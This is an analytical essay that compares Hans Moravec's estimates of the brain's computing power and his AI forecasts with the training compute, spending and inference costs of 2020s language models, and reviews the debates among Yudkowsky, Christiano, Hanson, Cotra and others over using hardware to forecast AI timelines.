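xAI trained Grok 4 on Colossus, a cluster of about 200,000 GPUs in Memphis, Tennessee. Each GPU can do about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the whole cluster peaks at about 2 × 10^20, or two million brains by Moravec's figure. At that speed it would take 29 days to do 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Large clusters run well below their peak, and at 30 percent of it the same work would take 96 days.

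Researchers often measure clusters in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would have the same peak speed. One H100 has about the computing speed of ten brains by Moravec's figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Brains by Moravec's figure | 90 percent interval, in brains |
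|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 17 million | 13 to 22 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 16 million | 10 to 25 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 12 million | 8 to 17 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 10 million | 6 to 16 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 6 million | 6 to 7 million |

The OpenAI estimate is the best supported, because the company disclosed that its data centres had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing grew about 17-fold in those two years, faster than its power use, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta have wide ranges because their parent companies also use AI chips for other things, such as recommending videos and advertisements.

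Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has computing power equal to about 700,000 H100 chips, uses 1.1 gigawatts of power and had capital costs of $35 billion. That is about $5,000 per brain-equivalent by Moravec's estimate, more than four times the average of $1,143 for the chips alone in late 2025. The site uses about 160 watts per brain-equivalent, roughly eight times as much as a human brain.

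Epoch AI calls New Carlisle the largest known AI data centre, though it gives that place to SpaceX's Colossus 2 in a November 2026 entry in *Our latest work*, a list of its recent research. A developer using all of New Carlisle for 100 days at 30 percent of peak speed could train a model with about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, more than three times Grok 4's total.

### Where the growth came from

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, more than twice as fast as the yearly doubling of computer power that Moravec saw in the late 1990s. Rapid growth began well before language models became popular. In 2022, Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable AI models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

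Cheaper computing explains only a small part of the fivefold yearly growth, since computing per dollar rose about 1.4-fold a year. Developers also had to increase their spending about 3.6-fold a year, including the cost of keeping the chips busy for longer. Measured in logarithms, which turn multiplied growth rates into shares that add up, lower prices account for about a fifth of the growth and higher spending for the other four-fifths.

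Training compute rose about 1,600-fold in the five years between GPT-3 and Grok 4, while the computing that a fixed budget could buy rose only about fivefold. Developers got the remaining factor of about 300 by spending more and training for longer. If prices kept falling at the same rate, GPT-3's 2020 training budget would pay for a run the size of Grok 4's in about 2042.

The growth came from developers using more chips, longer runs and faster chips. Epoch AI attributes about 40 percent of the growth among the ten largest models to more chips, and 48 percent among the five largest. It attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, although the 1.4-fold yearly rise in run length that it measured since 2020 would explain only about a fifth of fivefold yearly growth. Faster chips account for the rest, between a fifth and two-fifths.

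Runs cannot keep getting longer for many more years. A developer who starts a long run commits to today's chips and methods, while a competitor who waits can use better ones and still finish at the same time. Suppose both must finish by a date D, a run lasts T years, and the combined progress of hardware and algorithms grows at a continuous rate g. The useful work done by the deadline is then proportional to:

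T × e^(g × (D − T))

For a given finish date, a longer training run gets more computing time from its chips but must start earlier, with less efficient algorithms and less cost-effective hardware. The best length is 1/g, where g is the combined continuous growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and hardware cost-effectiveness. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and hardware 1.35 times as cost-effective, so g is about 1.4 per year and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach this length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers would have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

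Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that growth at this speed can continue for a few years, because OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their computing every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. Their computing could then grow only as fast as the world's. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and quadrupling computing annually from there would mean more than doubling that spending every year. Epoch AI thinks this would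 be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

### What Moravec expected people to pay

Moravec expected AI researchers to wait for cheap machines. David Villa, a commentator on his 1998 paper, asked why nobody would spend $20 million to reproduce human intelligence. Villa said that doing so would prove it was possible, and that a little more money might produce a machine cleverer than people, which could then design cheap and powerful successors.

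Moravec replied that the investment "would have to be in the hundreds of millions of dollars at least", because whoever buys a supercomputer must also pay to keep it supplied with work. He saw too little "perceived need or plausibility that it would pay off". He compared AI with atomic physics before the Second World War, an unusual interest that received little money until the atomic bomb changed governments' minds. In the 1960s governments had funded automatic translation and nuclear defence projects on a national scale, but computers were too far short of what was needed for even this money to close the gap.

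Moravec's price was a good guess. Grok 4 cost roughly $500 million to train, which is about $250 million in 1998 dollars, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 cost slightly less. OpenAI's budget shows that a whole research programme costs much more than one training run, but Moravec gave his price as a minimum.

Moravec was also right about demand in 1998, but demand has since changed. Epoch AI dates the boom to 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Even so, laboratories are still spending based on what they expect to earn. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the largest laboratories are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits.

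Moravec foresaw ways this might happen. He told Hanson that "Microsoft or someone else" might decide to give its researchers far more computing power, and Microsoft is now one of the companies that rent computers to OpenAI. He told Villa that if household robots sold well, market forces could generate investment "dwarfing any government program". Services that produce text and code attracted the investment instead.

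Moravec's mistake was to treat extra money as a one-time increase. He estimated that confiscating the computers of 99 percent of AI laboratories and giving them to the other 1 percent would put that 1 percent about seven years ahead, and he thought the political reaction would cut funding by 90 percent. The companies that now have the most computing instead raised new money for it and increased their budgets every year. Spending that grows several-fold a year is also exponential, and in the 2020s it grew faster than computing got cheaper. Moravec thought a crash programme might bring AI forward by a few years, but higher spending brought a training run the size of Grok 4's forward by about 17 years.

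### Training at the factory

Moravec was more accurate about how training would work. His plan to train programs on large factory computers and copy them into robots was based on existing software. By the late 1980s, programs that read printed text used rules written by hand. As computers passed 100 MIPS, developers replaced these programs with ones that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. The speech recogniser Sphinx II learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Training took months or years, but every customer received a copy of the trained program.

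Moravec pointed out that animals cannot copy what they have learned, so each one has to learn for itself. At 5,000 spans, Grok 4's training cost about $100,000 per span, or about 36 cents per hour of a brain's computing by Moravec's figure for the brain. That would be expensive for one artificial worker, but the model can be copied, and the cost per person is small when millions of people use it.

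Moravec supposed the factory's computer would be perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robot's. That ratio still fits large services. Developers often run their biggest models on a rack of 72 GPUs, and Colossus is about 1,100 times as fast as one of Nvidia's GB200 racks in 16-bit arithmetic. It is about 900,000 times as fast as an RTX 5080 graphics card in a home computer.

Moravec did not foresee how large the training machines would become. A machine a thousand times as powerful as a robot's brain-equivalent computer would do 10^17 operations a second. It could have trained GPT-3 in 36 days, but GPT-4 would have taken nearly seven years and Grok 4 about 160 years.

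### The arithmetic of one answer

Running a model takes far less computing than training it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts two FLOP per active parameter per token, plus some for attention, the step in which the model compares a token with earlier ones. In many recent models, only some parameters are active for any one token. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral AI released in October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token.

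Mistral Large 4 uses about 10^11 FLOP per token, not counting attention. At 100 tokens a second, faster than most people read, it does 10^13 FLOP/s, a tenth of Moravec's figure for the brain. At the pace of a person speaking 150 words a minute, or three to four tokens a second, it would need about a three-hundredth of his figure. The faster rate is 1 percent of Carlsmith's brain figure of 10^15 FLOP/s and 0.01 percent of Bostrom's upper figure.

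The model also needs about 1 percent of the memory Moravec estimated for the brain. At one byte each, its parameters take up 1.05 terabytes, compared with his 100 terabytes. They still need about 33 times the memory of an RTX 5090, so the model does not fit on a home graphics card, even though the card could do the arithmetic.

### Why real use takes more

A model has to process the prompt before it answers. Mistral Large 4 needs about 8 × 10^14 FLOP to process 8,000 tokens, which would take a brain-equivalent machine eight seconds, and 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP to process 128,000 tokens, which would take just over two minutes. Generating a 1,000-token answer would take the same machine one second. Attention adds more computation for long prompts because each token is compared with every earlier one, so doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples that part of the work.

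Epoch AI estimated that if all the world's Blackwell GPUs ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, they could write 20 billion tokens per second when every 1,000 tokens of output followed an 8,000-token prompt. The estimate fell to 6 billion with a 25,000-token prompt and 500 million with a 128,000-token prompt. Software that works through a task in many steps, such as writing and testing code, tends to have the longest prompts.

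Reasoning models also write tokens that users may never see. If Mistral Large 4 wrote 10,000 reasoning tokens before a 500-token answer, it would do 21 times as much arithmetic as the answer alone requires. At 100 tokens a second, it would still compute at a tenth of the rate Moravec estimated for the brain, but the user would wait 105 seconds for the full answer instead of five.

Memory speed often limits a model more than arithmetic does. To write 100 tokens a second at one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4's hardware has to read 49 gigabytes for every token, or 4.9 terabytes a second. One GPU in a GB200 rack can read eight terabytes a second, so this would use about 60 percent of its memory speed but only about 0.2 percent of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers. (The weights would not fit on one GPU in any case. They need the memory of at least six.)

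Operators get round this by serving many users at once, so that the GPUs read each weight from memory once and use it for the whole group. In Epoch AI's calculation for a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts, memory is the limit until about 870 people share the rack. With 25,000-token prompts the number falls to 130, because attention takes up more of the arithmetic. Operators can also have a small, fast model predict several tokens ahead and the large one check the predictions together, which raises a rack's token output by 1.6 to 2 times.

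Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 test runs of an earlier Kimi model and found that the chips reached about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed. With these corrections, it calculates that a GB200 rack generates about 400,000 tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts.

Counting FLOP/s can be misleading, even for AI. Epoch AI also measured chips by how well they run software agents, accounting for memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing speed grew only 2.6-fold.

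### Many copies at once

A single conversation uses less computing power than Moravec estimated for a brain, but companies run a great many conversations at once. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that providers process about 40 quadrillion tokens every three months, or five billion a second. If each token took 10^11 FLOP, the world would be using 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is five million times Moravec's figure for a brain. In about twelve days, that would add up to the compute used to train Grok 4. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind this traffic are, and many are probably much smaller than this calculation assumes.

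Epoch AI inferred from reported figures that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for inference and half for research and development. In 2024, a larger share went to research and development.

Epoch AI also estimated how many agents the world could run at once on the AI chips shipped through 2027, based on the chips' memory. The estimate was 33 million to 171 million for the most advanced models, and billions for efficient open ones.

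## Did capable AI arrive when the hardware did?

Moravec expected machines with human abilities to follow once researchers could afford enough hardware. Supercomputers passed his 1988 estimate of the brain's computing power in 2002 and his 1998 estimate in 2005, but no machine with human abilities followed. Whether this counts against him depends on which computers he meant. If he meant the first computer that was fast enough, he predicted AI for about 2010 and was wrong. If he meant computers that ordinary researchers could afford, he predicted it for 2028 or later, which is still to come.

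### What Moravec forecast for AI itself

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, reads Moravec in the first way. In the essay's imagined conversation, a character called Moravec predicts in 1988 that "strong AI", a machine with general human intelligence, will arrive around 2010, when supercomputers reach 10 teraops. Yudkowsky treats this as the first in a line of failed predictions and concludes that nobody can predict when AI will arrive by estimating how much computing a brain does. His main target was a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated a 50 percent chance of "transformative AI", with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, by 2052.

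Several readers objected in the comments. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called the reading uncharitable and traced it to one sentence in *Mind Children*. In it, Moravec expected the 10 teraops "required for a humanlike computer" to be available in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. That sentence gives dates for hardware. Christiano read Moravec as forecasting AI somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with wide margins. Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, argued for 2028, because page 68 of the book has the words "Human equivalence in 40 years". Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, skimmed the book and found that the forty years referred to computing power on a personal computer. He also found a passage about robots that would work alongside people in half a century, reasoning far better than people and seeing and moving roughly as well.

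Moravec's own summary of *Mind Children* supports the later dates. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he wrote that the book had "rescheduled" humanlike performance for $10,000 personal computers in forty years. His forecast of human competence in multimillion-dollar computers within twenty years had appeared in updates of his 1978 article, not in the book. In 2004 he recalled that by the mid-1980s, before he wrote the book, "even an AI supercomputer seemed unlikely". He misremembered the $10,000 price, which the book gave as $1,000, but he was consistent about the kind of machine.

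So the book did not forecast strong AI in 2010. Yudkowsky's reading is understandable, because Moravec did say a humanlike computer required 10 teraops. From that, a reader could infer that a 2010 supercomputer would become humanlike if AI researchers could use it, but Moravec didn't expect them to have access to one.

Yudkowsky replied that Moravec may have changed his argument between 1988 and 1998, as the earlier prediction came to look less likely. The argument did change, but less than this suggests. In 1988 Moravec predicted human equivalence around 2028 and the $1,000 machine around 2030. In 1998 he expected the hardware in homes before 2030 but humanlike competence in forty years, or about 2038. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in the same discussion that the 1998 paper treats hardware as a precondition, after which research still needs time, and that Moravec did not say how much.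 But Moravec did give loose estimates. The preface implies about a decade, and the paper allows half a century from 1998 for machines to match people at everything.

| Written | What Moravec expected | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, *Mind Children*, page 68 | Human equivalence | 2028 | 40 |
| 1988, *Mind Children*, later passage | Robots that reason better than people and move as well | About 2038 | 50 |
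| 1995, interview with *Wired* | Robots as smart as people | 2040 | 45 |
| 1998, preface | Humanlike competence in $1,000 computers | About 2038 | 40 |
| 1999, *Robot* | Human-level machines | 2040 | 41 |
| 2008, magazine article | A freely moving machine with human intellect | 2040 | 32 |

The 1995 date comes from a record kept by Elon University. The 1999 date comes from a description of the finished book, *Robot* (1999), in which Moravec also expected machines to surpass people by 2050. The publisher's descriptions of *Mind Children* also differ by a decade, giving forty years for the 1988 edition and fifty for the 1990 paperback.

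The table also bears on Yudkowsky's argument from Platt's law, a half-serious rule from the writer Charles Platt that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Moravec's forecasts from the 1970s fit the spirit of the rule, because their dates passed and he made new ones. But from 1995 to 2008 he kept to 2040, so the distance shrank from 45 years to 32. The rule would have given 2025 in 1995 and 2038 in 2008, so only his last forecast comes close to it.

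### The typical researcher's computer or the largest one

In 1998 Robin Hanson asked which hardware was supposed to set the pace of AI progress. Moravec blamed AI's slow early decades on researchers being limited to computers of about 1 MIPS. The price of that speed fell from $100,000 for a VAX in the 1980s to about $10,000 for a Sun-3 workstation and, by 1990, $1,000 for a low-end personal computer. Hanson pointed out that if progress depends on the median researcher's machine, a government could speed it up by firing nearly all researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest, and that if it depends on the largest machine any AI researcher can use, Moravec needed to show how large that was between 1960 and 1990.

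Moravec answered that AI never had the money for supercomputers, most of which were in laboratories that designed nuclear weapons or broke codes. He thought that concentrating the equipment in 1 percent of the laboratories would have gained about seven years but lost 90 percent of the funding. Hanson replied that this would still be worthwhile by Moravec's logic, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers leaves each with ten times as much.

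Moravec answered with his toy model, in which the price of computing halves every year. A researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, so a thousand researchers with one workstation each cost $200 million a year. In the model, he fires some of the researchers and gives the rest bigger machines.

| Researchers | Computer for each, per year | Year the hardware is fast enough |
|---|---|---|
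| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 |

Spending on computers is $100 million a year in every row, and only the number of researchers sharing it changes. Halving the staff doubles each researcher's computing power and saves a year. Moravec doubted that the smallest teams could use this advantage, because he thought discoveries depended on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He also thought the ten researchers' results might take several more years to reach the public, since few uses would justify spending $10 million a year on one AI.

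Hanson called this the start of a model. It lacked a production function, a rule for how many successful experiments a given number of people and machines produce. Without one, he noted, the best plan might be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware becomes cheap enough. That plan is absurd if research has to happen in sequence, with each result suggesting the next experiment. Moravec assumed something like this when he said ten people could not do the work in fourteen years, but he never included it in his calculations.

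### What the record supports

The history of language models suggests that capable AI depended more on the largest computers than on affordable ones. In 2020 a researcher could buy a brain-equivalent GPU for roughly $10,000, close to the machine Moravec remembered forecasting. GPT-3, released that year, would have taken about a hundred years to train on that GPU at full speed. OpenAI trained the model on a large cluster, and each later advance in size came from a few companies with very large clusters.

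Moravec's 1998 paper already contained evidence for this. It described chess, oil exploration and intelligence gathering as fields that kept access to the largest computers, and said "a summerlike air" already surrounded them. Over forty years, chess programs went from hopeless to world champion as the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. If progress had depended on the typical researcher's machine, chess should have stalled along with everything else.

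But a cluster both trains the final model and lets many researchers run experiments. The researcher Carl Shulman, who wrote the most popular comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that extra computing also improves AI indirectly, because it allows more experiments and makes new methods worth trying. The large developers' budgets include heavy spending on experiments. Hanson's two possibilities are therefore less distinct than they looked in 1998, when a laboratory had to choose between a few people with a supercomputer and many with workstations. The companies of the 2020s raised enough money for both. OpenAI's planned computing budget for 2026, about $50 billion, is 500 times the sum in Moravec's example, and in his model a 500-fold increase brings the date forward nine years.

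The supercomputers that passed Moravec's figure are a weak test of whether capable AI arrives with the hardware. Hardly anyone used them for AI, so they show only that hardware doesn't become intelligent unless people try to make it so. They were also too slow for the method that eventually worked. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which would have taken BlueGene/L more than thirty years at the 281 teraflops it reached in late 2005. Finishing in 100 days requires a machine that sustains about 36 petaflops. If the speed of the fastest supercomputers grew steadily between Roadrunner in 2008 and Frontier in 2022, it reached that level in about 2015.

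Measured by the roughly 3 × 10^23 operations used to train GPT-3, a capable language model arrived about five years after the hardware did, while Moravec's brain figure suggests a delay of fifteen years. The shorter delay supports his claim that hardware sets the pace. But this measure doesn't help with forecasting, because it takes the requirement from a model that already exists, and no one in 1998 could have known that this figure would matter. GPT-3 is also not human-level.

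Researchers spent some of those five years developing new methods. The transformer, the design that GPT-3 and its successors use, dates from 2017. Yudkowsky asks whether anyone could match GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, with the methods known before 2017 and only about twice the computing. He thinks the methods of 2006 plainly could not play professional-level Go on 8 to 16 times the computing of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because researchers were then only beginning to work out how to train networks with several layers.

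### Speed as one condition among several

Wlodzislaw Duch had objected to Moravec in 1998 that speed was necessary, but so was the "proper structure of intelligent machines". He recalled Japan's fifth-generation project, which advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second and achieved little. The unsolved problems he listed included representing complicated knowledge, building common sense, handling time and space, and giving a machine a body. He considered chess easy to structure, Go harder and everyday thinking much harder.

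Moravec replied that scale mattered more than most AI researchers believed. The human brain is only 1,000 times larger than a mouse's, he said, yet nobody expects a mouse to reason like a person. The computers of early AI fell short of the human brain by a factor of 100 million. In his essay *Ripples and Puddles*, he discussed the view that hardware was already sufficient and only concepts were missing. He found this view plausible for reasoning but "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second.

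Language models have since dealt with part of Duch's list by learning to predict text, which gave them a great deal of everyday knowledge that nobody had to write down as rules. Hanson had said that many researchers considered their fields to be limited by knowledge rather than by computing. Once a program can learn from text, more computing also brings more knowledge, which supports Moravec's argument. Language models also support Duch's argument, because they needed a method for learning from text as well as more computing.

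Language models also arrived by a route Moravec had advised against. He told Hanson that AI's founders made "a giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by reproducing only the conscious surface of thought. He proposed building up from the unconscious skills of animals, with four generations of robots comparable to a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a person, each taking about a decade. Language models instead learned from text, which is mostly a product of conscious thought, without going through the animal stages first.

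Robots are the clearest test of Moravec's claim, because he named the skill, the date and the computing power. In a 2008 Scientific American article, he wrote that about 10,000 MIPS, the speed of that year's MacBook, would be enough to guide a mobile robot reliably through unfamiliar surroundings. By 2010, he expected person-sized robots that would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Such robots had not arrived by then, although the computing power was available.

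His account of the robot business suggests why. Customers lost interest when they found that changing a robot's route required an expensive specialist. They also rejected machines that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs, and he put the minimum at six months without a failure. Engineers reached that reliability by fixing the most common faults, then the next most common, which takes time in the field however fast the processor is. In 1995 the experimental vehicle Navlab V used a 25-MIPS laptop to steer itself for more than 95 percent of a drive across the United States. That little computing was enough for most of the motorway driving, but the remaining few percent was a different problem.

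Moravec wrote that if he was wrong and computer power did not eventually bring human abilities, researchers would find specific skills that robots could not manage even with enough computing for a whole brain. The household robots he expected by 2010 did not appear, but this does not prove him wrong by that test, because the computers he had in mind for them matched a guppy's brain. The chips of the 2020s reach his estimate for a human brain, so a lasting failure to match some human skill would now count against him.

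### Are the models of 2026 human-level?

Moravec expected machines to master chess and theorem proving first. He placed social interaction among the last human strengths they would match, alongside movement and hand-eye coordination, and thought they would match all of these by about 2048. Language models now hold conversations and write and test software. Conversation is only part of social interaction, but it came decades before that date and well ahead of the physical skills. *Mind Children* was closer on the order, because it predicted robots that would reason better than they perceived or moved.

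In software, forecasters have set a definite threshold for capable AI. The group AI Futures calls it the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In April 2026 the group reported that one of its members, Kokotajlo, had moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and that his colleague Eli Lifland had moved his earlier by a similar amount. These dates imply that neither thought AI had reached the threshold by spring 2026. Companies have released stronger models since.

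Mid-2028, the date forecast for the Automated Coder, is forty years after *Mind Children*. The match with Moravec's forecast is mostly luck, since the Automated Coder covers one profession and Moravec meant human abilities in general. But the date means the forecast Cannell attributes to him is still open.

People who agree about what AI models can do still disagree about how much further the models have to go. In the online dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, one participant argues that a very strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormously rich search. He objects to the inference that models will keep succeeding at novel tasks because they have succeeded at more and more of them. He expects others to reply that the models may already be creative, or that they may not need to be if they can help human researchers build something that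 is. Like Hanson and Moravec, the two sides disagree about how much weight to give a trend, and a longer list of solved tasks will not settle that.

### Hardware as a guide to dates

Yudkowsky argues, without relying on the 2010 reading, that the date of strong AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot the first, but nobody can plot the other two, and not knowing either one is enough to make the forecast unreliable. The brain's computing power doesn't settle how much an AI would need, because evolution's design need not resemble an engineer's. Yudkowsky is confident that a good enough design would need less computing than a brain. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel some work that a fast processor could do in sequence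 with less computing.

He also compares computing power with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He argues that it is just as silly to forecast AI for the year in which computers match the brain's computing power.

Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, accepted the challenge in a reply included in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the debate by the blogger Scott Alexander. Karnofsky said he would be interested in watts if AI had improved steadily as it used more of them, if machines had shown insect-like abilities at insect-like power, and if their power consumption were just now approaching the brain's. These conditions have roughly held for computing but never for electricity. This seems a good answer because it makes the comparison depend on a track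 record, which Moravec made an early attempt to assemble from robots and chess programs.

Shulman argues that computing has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of people working on AI by only a few orders. Events such as the end of Dennard scaling, which slowed the growth of hardware but not of research staff, help to separate the two effects, and he thinks the evidence suggests that hardware contributed more to AI progress. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that this could be true even though old programs cannot match new ones, because each method improves with more computing up to a point and then stalls, and a new method mostly raises that point. Vanessa Kosoy asked why the relation between computing and performance should stay smooth across such different methods, and no one in the exchange explained it.

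Cotra's report shows how uncertain such forecasts are. Her estimates of the computing needed to train human-level AI ran from 10^24 FLOP, based on one person's childhood, to 10^41, based on the whole of evolution. If computing per dollar kept doubling every 1.7 years, as it has recently, falling prices would take almost a century to cover that range. Grok 4, the largest training run with a public estimate, used 500 times her lowest figure. Her three estimates based on present-day neural networks started at 10^30. The improvement in algorithms she assumed would reduce the lowest of these by 2026, but it would still be 250 to 500 times Grok 4's total. Models have become useful with far less computing than the amount she thought most likely to matter.

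Chess gives one measure of how much software can change when a capability arrives. Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with a modern program. Modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing Fritz used, and modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a thousandfold. Twenty years of better programming was therefore equivalent to 5.6 doublings of computing, or nearly ten years of falling prices at the recent rate. Software mattered far more when Christiano asked what it would take to play at the level of 2015, because the old programs could not reach that level on any practical amount of hardware.
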